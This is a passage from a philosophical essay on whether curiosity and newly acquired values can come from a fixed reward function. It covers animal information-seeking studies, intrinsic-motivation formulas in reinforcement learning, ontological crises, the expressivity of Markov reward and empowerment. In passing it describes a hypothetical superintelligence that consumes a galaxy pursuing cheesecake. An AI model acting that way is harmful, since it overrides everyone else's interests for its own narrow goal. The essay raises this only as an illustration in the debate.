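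People were willing to pay 1.06 cents for the cue when the payment was uncertain and 0.72 cents when they already knew what they would get, so only about a third of a cent clearly depended on there being anything to find out. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money would reach their accounts.

The experiment also gives some idea of what people wanted to know. Suppose one offer gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chances, and another gives 0, 5 or 10 with chances of ¼, ½ and ¼. Learning the result provides 1 bit of information for the first offer and 1.5 bits for the second. But the first offer varies more, with a standard deviation of 5 rather than about 3.5. Both people and monkeys valued information more for offers like the first. They seem to have cared about how much was at stake, not the number of bits. This limits what we can learn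 from the experiment about theorems, because the mathematician may have nothing at stake in whether her conjecture is true, apart from wanting to know.

### Good news and misplaced foraging

Some animals give up far more for information than people do. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that pigeons and starlings prefer an option that tells them early whether food is coming, even when it yields only a fifth as much food. Rats also prefer the informative option, but they stop choosing it when they have to give up a lot for it. Goldfish showed no preference.

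The explanation that best suits the reduction thesis is that animals choose the informative option to see the signal for food, which has become a conditioned reinforcer. But ordinary temporal-difference learning doesn't predict this preference. Suppose the animal gets food worth 1 on half of the trials, so it expects 0.5. Good news raises the expected value to 1, a prediction error of +0.5, and bad news lowers it to 0, an error of −0.5. These errors cancel on average, so the news brings no benefit. The explanation works only if bad news counts for less than good news. If it counts half as much, the average error is $0.5\times 0.5-0.5\times 0.25=+0.125$, which gives the informative option a small bonus.

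Pigeons fit this account fairly well, since they show little interest in signals that clearly indicate only bad outcomes. Rats fit it less well, because they prefer the informative option even when no distinctive signal indicates food. Monkeys seem to look for cues partly to reduce their uncertainty and partly to see good news, as Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016) found in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*.

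Most mathematicians look for counterexamples to their own conjectures, which someone who wanted only good news would avoid doing. This doesn't settle whether they value the knowledge as an end, because finding a counterexample early can save years of work.

Another explanation is based on foraging. A wild starling that learns that no food is coming can leave and search elsewhere, so early information is useful to it. In the laboratory it can't leave, but its brain may still respond as if it could. Ajuwon and colleagues point out that, if so, the starling's choices needn't reflect curiosity. But even if the preference for early information evolved because information led to food, the starling needn't treat information as a means to food, just as people don't eat cake as a means to reproduction.

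### Juice and information in the same neurons

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues also recorded from 375 neurons in the lateral habenula, a small, evolutionarily old structure that influences dopamine neurons. Many tracked the total value of an offer to the monkey, combining the juice with the early cue, and fired less for offers the monkey liked more. When the experimenters passed a weak electrical current through the structure, the monkey's choices shifted as if the offer had lost some of its value. In the pallidum, which sends signals to the habenula, neurons more often combined only some of the relevant features. Earlier work on part of the prefrontal cortex had found mostly separate codes for information and juice.

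These results support what *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (2018) calls the "common currency" hypothesis, that the brain uses some of the same machinery to process information and reward. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (2024) describes related findings that the same dopamine neurons responded both to unexpected information about food and to the food itself.

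A monkey that gives up juice for information has to compare the two, so its brain must put them on a common scale. This does not show that information is an innate reward, because the habenula could represent innate and learned values in the same way. Money, for example, is a learned reward, and people compare it with food every day.

### Three formulas for curiosity

In machine learning, curiosity usually takes the form of an intrinsic reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the main approach as a weighted sum,

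$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{int}}+\beta\,r_{\text{ext}},$$

where $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the reward from the task and $r_{\text{int}}$ the reward for curiosity. Researchers differ over what to use for $r_{\text{int}}$.

The simplest choice is *prediction error*. The agent predicts what it will see next and receives a larger reward the more wrong it is, for example $(x-\hat x)^2$ for a prediction $\hat x$ and an observation $x$. This sends the agent towards things it doesn't understand, but it also makes pure noise attractive. Suppose the agent watches someone toss a fair coin and counts heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, so it receives 0.25 on every toss, however long it watches, and might never look at anything else.

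A reward for *learning progress* avoids this trap because it depends on how much prediction error falls over time. Once the agent has found its best prediction for the coin, its error stays at 0.25 and it earns no more reward. The compression reward Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 works similarly. Ajuwon and colleagues cite evidence that infants look longer at sequences that teach them faster, and that adults who are free to choose among online games explore them in ways that maximise learning. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game of hide-and-seek with no reward. The monkeys tended to press buttons that made a puppet appear in moderately unpredictable places, whereas an agent rewarded for prediction error would have chosen the most unpredictable ones.

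However, learning progress is a poor guide to hard problems. The mathematician may spend three years on a conjecture without getting any better at it, while a book of puzzles would bring her progress every evening. An agent rewarded for learning progress would choose the puzzles.

*Predicted information gain* looks ahead instead. Fritz Sommer proposed it in work that Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 2* summarises. The agent chooses the action that it expects to fill in most of the missing information in its model of the world, much as a scientist chooses an experiment. One standard way to express expected gain is mutual information,

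$$I(M;X)=H(M)-H(M\mid X).$$

$H(M)$ is the agent's uncertainty, in bits, about which model $M$ is correct, and $H(M\mid X)$ is the uncertainty it expects to have left after observing $X$.

Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A toss has a 0.25 probability of landing tails, which would prove the coin is fair, and a 0.75 probability of landing heads, which would leave 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain from a toss is therefore $1-0.75\times 0.92\approx 0.31$ bits. Once the agent knows the coin is fair, the gain from another toss is zero, even though the agent still can't predict how the coin will land.

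### If curiosity is innate

A defender of the reduction thesis can add curiosity to the core, as Singh and colleagues would. The animal experiments make this addition reasonably credible, and it explains why the mathematician would work on a theorem with no use.

But if the innate reward is for knowing, then people want knowledge for its own sake. The reply therefore contradicts the thesis, which was supposed to show that people value knowledge only as a means to something else.

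The defender could say instead that the reward is relief from uncertainty, as in the model that Bennett and colleagues used, so that knowledge is only a means to relief. But then the mathematician could get the same relief by becoming falsely convinced of the theorem, or by forgetting she ever asked about it. This view also predicts that she will avoid new open problems, since every one adds to her uncertainty, but mathematicians tend to seek them out and even publish lists of them.

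Neither version explains why one theorem matters more to her than another. If she is 60% confident in her conjecture, settling it would give her 0.97 bits of information. Finding out whether the $10^{100}$th digit of π is even would give her a full bit, but she has no interest in it. No yes-or-no question can yield more than 1 bit, so on this measure solving the most famous open problem in mathematics is worth no more to her than learning the result of a coin toss.

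The defender can improve the measure by also counting what a theorem would teach her about other questions. A result that settles forty further conjectures would then easily beat a digit of π. But the calculation has to take account of her limited powers of reasoning. An ideal reasoner who knew the axioms would already know every theorem that follows from them, so no proof would give it any information. (Researchers have tried several ways of measuring how interesting a theorem is.)

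Castelfranchi makes the same objection in general terms. He accepts that people have a final goal of acquiring knowledge, but thinks this goal is too general to explain why they want some pieces of knowledge more than others. Someone who simply wanted to save money would still care whether she saved $10 or $1,000. He suggests that people rank knowledge by its likely future uses or by their interest in the field it belongs to. Elsewhere he says a belief can also be important because it supports and explains many others, whatever goals it serves.

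That last idea suits theorems best, since mathematicians often prize a result that explains why several others are true. However, the mathematician needed years of training to see what explains what. An innate drive might account for her wanting to know things in general, but her interest in this theorem depends mostly on what she has learned. The defender can still claim that earlier rewards taught her the standards she uses to pick out theorems. That would return the argument to conditioned reinforcement, and adding curiosity to the core would have explained only part of her interest.

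### Would any capable agent be curious?

An activity is *instrumentally convergent* if agents with very different final goals all have reason to do it. Finding things out is a good candidate, because knowledge helps with almost any goal. People disagree about whether capable agents would also become curious in the human sense, wanting knowledge for its own sake.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligent AIs probably would not be curious. An agent could investigate things purely because it had estimated the value of the information, without enjoying discovery at all. It could do this even when it couldn't foresee how the information would be useful. For example, a curious person might dig up an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and find treasure. An agent without curiosity could learn from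 such cases that odd things are sometimes valuable for unforeseeable reasons, and adopt a policy of checking them whenever doing so takes little effort.

According to the essay, an agent like this would have no reason to give itself a love of discovery. People open car doors to get into cars, and it would be strange for them to want a drug that made opening the doors delightful. An agent that started out curious might even replace its curiosity with something more efficient. Human curiosity often misses what is useful. For example, the mathematics of lightning bores many students, though it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

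The case for building in curiosity is that a new learner has no idea what matters, so it can't estimate the value of an answer. Aubret and colleagues give the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before receiving any reward. An agent that explores at random almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from. An additional reward for novelty or information gives it something to learn from in the meantime. Some people conclude that any agent that has to learn about a complex world needs such a drive, whatever its other goals. But the drive may need steering, because a curious agent with no other interests could spend its whole existence studying the colours of pebbles or the endless patterns that a simple program produces.

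Both arguments could be right, because they apply to different stages of learning. A beginner may need a built-in reward for finding things out, while an expert can estimate what an answer is worth. Whether the expert would lose its early curiosity depends on how it learns. A full calculation of an answer's worth would cover every future decision it might affect, so real agents must use shortcuts, such as investigating strange noises. An agent may come to value the shortcut itself and keep valuing it after it stops being useful, as happens with other stored values. The essay accepts that something like this may happen in language models, whose final values could absorb strategies that began as means. So capable agents will probably investigate the world, but it is much less certain that they will care about knowledge for its own sake.

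An agent that sought knowledge only for its calculated usefulness would eventually stop seeking it. The essay describes a hypothetical superintelligence that wants nothing except tasty cheesecake. It uses up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then makes the best one until the end of time. If such an agent did mathematics, it would prove theorems only as long as they might lead to better cheesecake. It would then leave every remaining conjecture open, including those a mathematician would most want to settle.

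## The argument that a static reward function cannot value what is new

A superintelligence that wanted only cheesecake could learn all of number theory without a single theorem becoming an end for it. Its reward function would cover cheesecake, and nothing it learned would extend the list. People seem to be different. At forty, a mathematician can meet a concept that nobody had thought of when she was born, and within a year she may be organising her life around it. Some researchers conclude that her reward function can't have stayed the same. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

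1. As an agent learns, it adds new variables and concepts to its state space.
2. A reward function written beforehand gives these no value, or an arbitrary one.
3. Agents nevertheless work out whether new things are worth having.
4. So their reward function is not static.

The argument draws mainly on the work of Thomas Ringstrom. His *Reward is not Necessary* (2022) describes a simulated agent that has bodily needs but no reward signal. The agent dies if it fails to plan ahead, and it chooses goals by how much they would increase its *empowerment*, a measure of how far its actions can influence what it later observes. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, he argues that maximising reward is not enough for an agent that keeps taking on new goals, because the control problems become too complex. *A Unified Theory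 of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, which he wrote with Paul Schrater, comes closest to the steps above. They object that reward ties an agent's representations to "a fixed normative quantity", even though the agent may discover new systems to control.

Ringstrom wants to drop reward functions altogether, which goes further than saying that they change. An agent that plans and preserves itself without reward shows that reward isn't necessary for either, but the mathematician could still have a static reward function.

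### Twenty variables and a twenty-first

Ringstrom and Schrater point out that reward functions are difficult to define when an agent tracks many variables. Suppose that 20 yes/no variables describe the mathematician's situation, such as whether she has eaten, whether she has a job and whether she has proved her main lemma. They allow $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. Someone who rated one combination per second, without stopping, would need about 12 days to rate them all. With 40 variables, it would take about 35,000 years.

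No genome could contain such a table, but it wouldn't have to. A weighted sum,

$$r(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{20}w_i x_i,$$

covers every combination with only 20 weights. It is a crude rule. If a proof is worth nothing when it is finished but wrong, and a correct opening paragraph is worth nothing when the proof is unfinished, then "finished" and "correct" each get a weight of 0, and a finished, correct proof is worth 0 too. Adding a weight for every pair of variables fixes this at the cost of 190 more weights. Other rules are shorter still. A chess program rewarded only for the result has a reward for every position anyone will ever reach. So the count rules out reward tables and leaves static reward functions untouched.

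Now the mathematician learns a twenty-first concept, the *modular form*, a highly symmetric kind of function. The table doubles to 2,097,152 entries, because each old situation splits into one with modular forms and one without. The weighted sum has no weight for the new variable. Setting the weight to 0 would make her indifferent to modular forms in themselves, and choosing it at random might make her love or hate them for no reason.

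Giving a new concept zero reward is often fine, though. A child's tongue still detects sugar after she learns what a restaurant is, and it doesn't need to detect restaurants. Similarly, a reward function that responds to certain inputs will keep responding to them in situations the agent has only just learned to describe, but it can't give the new concept a reward of its own. That limit is harmless if new things matter only as means, so the second premise is a problem only for someone who thinks they can become ends.

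### When an old concept falls apart

New knowledge can also replace the concepts in which an agent's goals were stated. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its old goal may no longer have a definite meaning. Peter de Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

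Suppose a geometer in 1750 wants to discover truths about space and regards Euclid's theorems as such truths. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians worked out consistent geometries in which one of Euclid's axioms is false. "Truth about space" could then mean either what follows from a set of axioms or which axioms physical space obeys. If the geometer's reward function gave 1 for a truth about space, it would not determine how much to give for a theorem of the new geometry that may not describe physical space. In the modular forms example, the 20 old weights still worked, but here the variable that the function rewarded no longer exists.

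As a repair, De Blanc suggests that the agent find the mapping under which states in the new model behave as much as possible like states in the old one, and use it to carry the old utilities across. For example, a theorem of the new geometry that matches the old state "truth about space" (worth 1) with probability 0.7 and "idle speculation" (worth 0) with probability 0.3 gets a utility of 0.7.

The repair is sensible but conservative. Every new utility is an average of old ones, so nothing in the new ontology can be worth more than the best thing in the old one. For example, the procedure doesn't allow a geometer to come to value the new geometries more than anything in Euclid.

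Ontological crises make the second premise much more convincing for goals that people state in concepts, but they are less of a problem for a physiological core. A sugar detector doesn't rely on a theory of sugar, so no discovery in chemistry would leave its response undefined. The crises therefore count against the view that adopted goals are a source of reward at least as much as they count against the reduction thesis.

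### Values in the way people divide possibilities

Another argument places some of a person's values in her state space, so that her reward function, static or not, never contained all of them. How she groups her options affects what she does. Suppose the mathematician can choose among four problems, two in number theory that would be worth 6 and 2 to her and two in analysis that would be worth 8 and 2. She knows only how each group has gone on average. If she groups the problems by field, she compares an average of 4 with an average of 5 and takes a problem from analysis. If she notices that the problems worth 6 and 8 both involve a symmetry and groups those together, she compares 7 with 2 and takes a symmetrical one, even though her reward function is the same.

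Her categories may also preserve values she has given up. Perhaps she trained among *constructivists*, who accept a proof that something exists only if it shows how to find the thing. She now rejects constructivism and gets no satisfaction from constructive proofs. But when she plans her week, she still begins by asking which problems have a constructive solution, and this affects which ones she works on. According to the argument, she is ambivalent because she rejects constructivism in her explicit judgements but still partly values it in how she divides up her options.

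If abandoned values survive in people's categories, those categories can't simply follow from what people currently find rewarding, and there is some evidence that they don't. Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018) asked French and German speakers to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. It seems unlikely that they did so because they find changes of direction more rewarding. But the study concerned language and did not test whether abandoned values survive, so that still needs to be tested directly.

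A critic can say that the former constructivist just has a bad habit, which she would drop once somebody pointed it out. The defender of the argument answers that she could restore consistency by changing either her categories or her explicit judgement. On this view, someone who picks up the habit of sorting problems by symmetry from a colleague gains some reason to care about symmetry. That seems too generous, because sorting the post by size doesn't give anyone a reason to care about size.

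The argument also applies only to agents with limited powers of calculation. An ideal agent that could weigh every possibility separately would make the same choices however it grouped them. Grouping does affect people's choices, but this also supports the view that the reward function is fixed. If new categories can change someone's choices while her reward function stays the same, then a change in what she pursues doesn't show that the function has changed.

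### Whether building a state space needs its own aim

Most reinforcement-learning theory starts from the *Markov assumption*, which is that the current state contains everything relevant to what will happen next. Real agents usually have to construct such a state. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this construction needs a principle other than reward. (Precup was also one of the four authors of "Reward is enough".)

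Harutyunyan and colleagues are interested in what the cognitive scientist David Kirsh called *spatial* action, which organises the workspace before or during a task. For example, a mathematician clears her desk and writes an intermediate result in a notebook. Expert Tetris players rotate pieces rapidly on the screen instead of in their heads, even though this takes extra moves. Such actions bring no direct reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that these actions may lead to more reward in the end, but distinguish this from the claim that maximising reward drives them.

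Their reason is that reward is a poor training signal here. If the state leaves out something important, the standard learning rule treats the effects of the missing information as noise. The agent may eventually discover that keeping a notebook increases its reward, but only through luck and a lot of averaging. Designers of deep reinforcement-learning systems routinely add separate objectives for learning good representations, which suggests that agents don't learn them well from the task reward alone.

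In place of reward, Harutyunyan and colleagues propose *coherence*, a good fit between an agent and its environment. They suggest representing it with complex numbers, which have a size and an angle. Let $\phi$ stand for a feature of the environment and $w$ for the weight the agent gives it. Their contribution to value is

$$w^*\phi=|w||\phi|\,\big[\cos(\theta_\phi-\theta_w)+i\sin(\theta_\phi-\theta_w)\big],$$

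where $\theta_\phi$ and $\theta_w$ are the two angles. With sizes of 2 and 3 and angles 60° apart, the real part is 3 and the imaginary part about 5.2. The imaginary part represents the agent's confusion. When the angles line up, it disappears and the real part rises to 6, although the environment has supplied no additional reward.

The agent in this scheme still maximises the real part of its value, so it could seek coherence as a means to higher value. Harutyunyan and colleagues hoped to avoid this instrumental motive. They reply that the increase in value comes from a different source, structure, but they leave the algorithms for later work, so no experiment shows whether the difference matters.

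A rival account relies only on reward. Ho and colleagues (2022) rate a simplified representation by the expected utility of the best plan someone can make with it, minus the effort of using it. In the example of the four problems, grouping by field leads to a choice worth 5 on average and grouping by symmetry to one worth 7. If the effort is 0.5 for the first grouping and 1 for the second, grouping by symmetry scores higher, at 6 against 4.5. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that approaches of this kind replace one hard optimisation problem with another and risk a regress, since the agent also needs a way to represent the problem of choosing representations. That objection is fair if the agent does the calculation in full, but evolution could have stopped the regress with rules of thumb. These rules would then be a second principle alongside reward, much as Harutyunyan and colleagues claim.

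Even if they are right, a drive that builds concepts is different from one that makes them valuable. The mathematician could have a well-organised understanding of modular forms but not want to do anything with them.

### Extending the value function

A defender of a static reward function can answer that the reward function doesn't have to cover new concepts, because the value function does. When the mathematician learns about modular forms, her value function gets a new input with a weight of 0, and the weight rises if using them leads to progress, just as the value of her last lemma did. She can also estimate their value before she has any experience with them. If she reads that modular forms would give her a 30% chance of completing a theorem worth 0.81, learning about them is worth about 0.24 to her.

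Ringstrom and Schrater's main example fits this reply well. A honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend on the far side of the mountains. It must drink on the way to stay alive, and it needs a key to open the mountain pass. A planner can work out that the key is worth fetching because it opens the pass, without anyone specifying a reward for keys.

They respond that value functions are brittle, because once the door, the lake or the reward changes, the numbers the agent has learned for the whole problem are out of date. There is also, according to Ringstrom and Schrater, no known way to learn separate value functions for the parts of such a problem and add them up to get the right value for the whole. This gives engineers a good reason to look for planners made of reusable parts, but it doesn't show that the badger needs a new ultimate aim when it finds a key.

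The third premise, that agents work out whether new things are worth having, is therefore ambiguous. If "worth having" means useful for something the agent already values, the premise is clearly true but compatible with a static reward function. If it means worth having as an end, a static list of ends would be too short, but the premise then needs evidence. Learning new concepts isn't evidence for it, because an agent could value every new concept only as a means.

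The mathematician's theorem is a test case for the reply. A theorem about modular forms can't have been on an innate list of rewards, so according to the reply, its value to her derives from rewards such as admiration and pay. If those rewards stopped and she never lost interest, the theorem's value to her would be more than an estimate of future reward in her value function.

But the boundary between a value function and a reward function can be unclear. Rigoli's cached values, for example, could belong to either. One criterion is that a reward corrects other values but nothing in the learning process corrects it, whereas ordinary learned values keep changing as rewards come in. By this criterion, the network in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent became a reward function once it stopped updating. Likewise, the mathematician has acquired a new reward if she learns which lemmas to value from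 her attachment to the theorem, and that attachment never depends on what the theorem brings her.

### A fixed function of a whole life

A second reply is that the mathematician's reward function is static even though her rewards change. Suppose she found only food and praise rewarding until she read a certain book at twelve, and has found theorems rewarding too ever since. We can describe her with two reward functions and a switch from the first to the second, or with a single function that takes her whole history as input. The single function always rewards food and praise, and rewards theorems only if she has already read the book.

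The same trick works for any change that experience causes. Let $h$ be everything that has happened to the agent up to now, $x$ its latest experience, and $R_{k(h)}$ the reward function that $h$ has left it with. Then define

$$F(h)=R_{k(h)}(x).$$

$F$ gives exactly the reward that the agent receives at each moment, and $F$ never changes. (If chance events in her brain also affect what she finds rewarding, the history has to include those.)

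*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* contains a similar construction for an agent with preferences over whole histories. If those preferences obey the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, some utility function $u$ represents them, and the reward for a new experience $t$ after history $h$ can simply be the change in utility:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

If the mathematician's life so far has a utility of 30 and proving the theorem would raise it to 34, the proof brings a reward of 4. These rewards add up to the total change in utility, because each step starts at the utility where the last one ended.

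So an agent that comes to value new things can have a static reward function, provided that the function may depend on the agent's whole history. But this doesn't support the reduction thesis, which requires the core reward to be innate and to consist of particular things. $F$ could give 1 for each theorem she proves after reading the book and 0 for everything else. That function is fixed, but it doesn't depend on food, pleasure or pain. A mathematical rearrangement can't show that the core reward meets either requirement.

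Another problem with the construction is that no possible change of heart could count as evidence against it, since any new attitude just becomes another clause in $F$. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that computing such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the history, which may be beyond any agent with limited resources. $F$ describes the mathematician from outside, and nobody thinks her brain stores it. Someone could write it down only after seeing how every possible life would have changed her.

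An agent that tried to maximise $F$ might not behave as the mathematician does. Suppose that theorems bring her a reward of 3 a year, and that if she spent a year sorting pebbles, with no reward, she would come to love it and get 10 a year from then on. Over ten years, theorems would bring her 30 and pebbles 90. An agent that maximised $F$ and foresaw this would sort pebbles. The mathematician, judging by what she cares about now, would probably be horrified at the idea. The two agents would get the same reward after the same history, but they would choose different histories. A changing reward function and a fixed function of history are therefore equivalent as records of reward, but may be quite different as explanations of what someone is trying to do.

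### What a single number can express

A *Markov reward* is a reward function whose only input is the agent's latest experience. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues treated a goal as a ranking of ways to behave and looked for rankings that no Markov reward can produce.

Consistency is a simple example. Suppose the mathematician is writing a book with two chapters and doesn't mind whether she uses notation A or notation B, so long as both chapters use the same one. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the rewards for using A in the first and second chapters, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the rewards for using B. However we choose the numbers,

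$$(a_1+a_2)+(b_1+b_2)=(a_1+b_2)+(b_1+a_2).$$

The two consistent books together earn the same total reward as the two inconsistent ones, so the consistent books can't both earn more than both inconsistent ones. If her situation in the second chapter includes a record of which notation she used in the first, the problem goes away, because the reward can be 1 when the notations match and 0 otherwise.

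Reward also fails to capture preferences about what an agent would do in situations that never arise. A designer might want an agent that never enters competitions but would give away the prize money if it somehow won. No reward for what actually happens can favour this agent over one that never enters but would keep the money. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives such cases as a reason to define goals as preferences over histories rather than over ways to behave.

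Under that definition, five axioms determine which preferences a Markov reward can express. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence means that if she prefers proving a theorem to winning a teaching prize, she also prefers a coin toss that gives her the theorem on heads to one that gives her the prize on heads, when tails gives the same outcome in both. Continuity requires that if she ranks one outcome between two others, she likes it exactly as much as some gamble between those two. A priority that allows no trade-offs, such as a child's safety over theorems, violates continuity.

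The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is about time. Together with the other four, it guarantees that utility has the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t$ is an experience, $h$ is what follows it, and $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose proving the theorem has a utility of 10 and a holiday 4. If an unpleasant week with $r=-2$ and $\gamma=0.5$ comes first, the utilities become 3 and 0. An earlier event can shrink the gap between two futures or close it, but it can't reverse their order. The mathematician might well reverse it. If a rival publishes a proof this week, she may prefer the holiday. A Markov reward can represent this only if what she observes later still shows that the rival got there first.

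Most of these limits are limits on memory, and a richer state removes them. A richer state also answers one of Ringstrom's complaints. *Reward is not necessary*, a forum post about his 2022 paper, quotes his example of video games that let a player carry at most 999 coins. He says that a standard value function would keep accumulating wealth regardless of the cap. But if the state includes how many coins the player has, the reward can be the number of new coins that fit, so a player with 990 coins who finds 50 gets a reward of 9.

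Ringstrom and Schrater's own planner is closer to reward maximisation than its description suggests. It uses the probability $f_g$ that an action achieves the goal and the probability $f_c$ that it breaks no constraint. The best achievable chance of success from state $x$ is

$$\kappa(x)=\max_a\Big[f_gf_c+(1-f_g)f_c\,E\,\kappa(x')\Big].$$

If the mathematician has a 0.2 chance each year of finishing her theorem and a 0.9 chance of keeping her funding, then $\kappa=0.18+0.72\,\kappa$, so her chance of ever finishing is about 0.64. But this equation has the same form as the one above, with $f_gf_c$ as the reward and $(1-f_g)f_c$ as the discount. The planner departs from scalar reward in its next step, when it chooses the fastest of the plans that are equally likely to succeed. Ranking the chance of success above speed in this way violates continuity, because no gain in speed can make up for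 any loss in that chance. Ringstrom and Schrater also have good reason to prefer their version because it records which goals the agent will reach and when, information that a summed total discards.

A commenter on *Reward is not necessary* objects that an agent without reward may still be maximising expected utility. Another participant replies that empowerment summed over a lifetime isn't a sensible quantity. But Ringstrom's agent seeks *gains* in empowerment, and the gains along a plan add up to the final level minus the starting level, which is a sensible utility for any one plan.

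Completeness is the axiom that new concepts make hardest to satisfy, and using richer states doesn't help. It requires preferences over all possible histories, including those that contain things the agent hasn't yet conceived of. Someone who has just heard of modular forms may have no view on whether a year studying them would be better than a year in Rome. That differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, an extra €10 for Rome would decide the matter, and it probably wouldn't. A theorist can stipulate that she already has a complete ranking of every possible sequence of sights and sounds, and that new concepts only help her discover it. But that assumes that all her values existed from the start, which is the claim in dispute.

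### A fixed rule for acquiring rewards

The last reply is that even if experience adds new rewards, it does so by a rule that stays the same. Such a rule resembles $F$, the function of a whole history, but claiming that it exists is much bolder. $F$ exists by definition for any agent that experience changes. A rule in the genome has to be short enough for genes to encode and must work in much the same way from infancy to old age, and research could show that people have no such rule. The regress of standards still makes the claim plausible, since nobody can have learned the first standard.

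Even if the rule exists, it would be misleading to call the mathematician's reward function static because of it. Children's innate ability to learn languages may follow fixed rules, but that doesn't mean a Korean speaker's Korean was fixed at birth. Similarly, one innate rule could lead one person to care most about number theory and another to care most about the cello.

Whether the rule supports the reduction thesis depends on its content. Under the rule "Find rewarding whatever has regularly come before food", every acquired reward would originate in the core. If the rule were instead "Find rewarding whatever the people around you pursue", acquired rewards might have no connection to the core, since those people could be pursuing anything. Even the food rule would support the reduction thesis only if it also removed each acquired reward once that reward stopped leading to the core.

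Ringstrom and Schrater face the same question, although they replace rewards with goals. They acknowledge that this seems only to move the problem, since one can then ask where the goals come from. Their answer is to seek gains in empowerment, which is itself a fixed rule, though not one defined in terms of food or pleasure.

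## Control over the future as a source of new value

Someone who had never seen a key could work out its value by comparing where she can go with and without it. *Empowerment* quantifies this comparison and is the most developed proposal for how new things could gain value when nobody has specified a reward for them. On this proposal, a mathematician would value a new lemma for the proofs it enables her to complete.

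### Counting reachable outcomes

Engineers call a telephone line or a radio link a *channel*, and the most information it can carry is its *capacity*. Empowerment treats the world around an agent as a channel, with the agent's next few actions as the input and what it later observes as the output. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, define the empowerment of a state $x$ as the capacity of that channel,

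$$C(x)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(X'\mid x)-H(X'\mid A,x)\big],$$

where $A$ is a sequence of actions, $X'$ is the state that follows, and $H$ measures uncertainty, here in bits. The first term is large when many different things could happen. The second is large when the agent can't tell which of them will happen even after it has chosen its actions. The difference is the part of the variety that the agent controls.

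If each sequence of actions has only one possible outcome, the second term is zero. The first term is largest, at $\log_2 N$, when the agent makes all $N$ reachable outcomes equally likely. Suppose a woman can reach 4 rooms without a key and 16 with it. Her empowerment is $\log_2 4=2$ bits without the key and $\log_2 16=4$ bits with it, so the key is worth 2 bits to her. A lemma is also worth 2 bits to the mathematician if she could finish any one of 4 theorems this year with her present methods and any one of 16 with the lemma.

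Eysenbach and Ji, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, link empowerment to *centrality*, a measure of how well placed a point is in a network. A valuable lemma would then be like a railway junction, worth reaching because of the lines that run from it.

Chance lowers empowerment. If the mathematician can either attempt a theorem or rest, and attempts always succeed, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If attempts succeed only half the time, a year without a theorem could follow either choice, and her empowerment falls to 0.32 bits, as if she could reach 1.25 outcomes.

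The maximum in the formula prevents useless actions from hiding useful ones. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picked actions at random, its choice would carry only about 0.08 bits of information about the result. If it used the last action half the time, its choice would carry the full 1 bit. A mathematician with 99 approaches that fail and one that proves a theorem also has 1 bit, provided she knows which one works.

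Learning a lemma raises a mathematician's empowerment only if her state includes what she knows and her model of the world predicts which proofs that knowledge will make feasible. This is because a lemma, unlike a key that opens new doors, changes nothing outside her head, and whatever follows from it already followed from the axioms. She can often guess which proofs a lemma will make feasible, but she can do so much less often for a concept she has only just met.

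Jung and colleagues measured the empowerment of a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid, looking three steps ahead. It ranged from the equivalent of about 5 distinct outcomes to about 16, depending on the situation. It was higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners, and it rose near a waiting passenger. With the passenger aboard, it rose near the destination, although the program contained no reward for deliveries. However, the simulation moved the taxi back to the middle after each delivery, which raised empowerment near the destination and makes this last result less impressive than it sounds.

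### Planning with option kernels

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. An agent with 5 possible actions has 125 sequences of three actions and nearly 10 million sequences of ten. Empowerment calculated from single actions therefore covers only the near future. Ringstrom and Schrater's framework in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* avoids this problem by planning in larger steps.

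Each step is an *option*, a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, such as "work on the lemma until I prove it or lose my funding". For every option, the planner calculates a *state-time option kernel*, a table of the probabilities of stopping in each state after each length of time, with successes and failures listed separately. Suppose the mathematician has a 0.5 chance of proving her lemma in one year, a 0.3 chance of needing two, and a 0.2 chance of losing her funding first. Once she has the lemma, she has a 0.6 chance of proving the theorem in one more year, a 0.3 chance of needing two, and a 0.1 chance of failing.

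To chain the two tables, the planner adds up all the ways of finishing at each date:

$$P(2\text{ years})=0.5\times 0.6=0.30,$$
$$P(3\text{ years})=0.5\times 0.3+0.3\times 0.6=0.33,$$
$$P(4\text{ years})=0.3\times 0.3=0.09.$$

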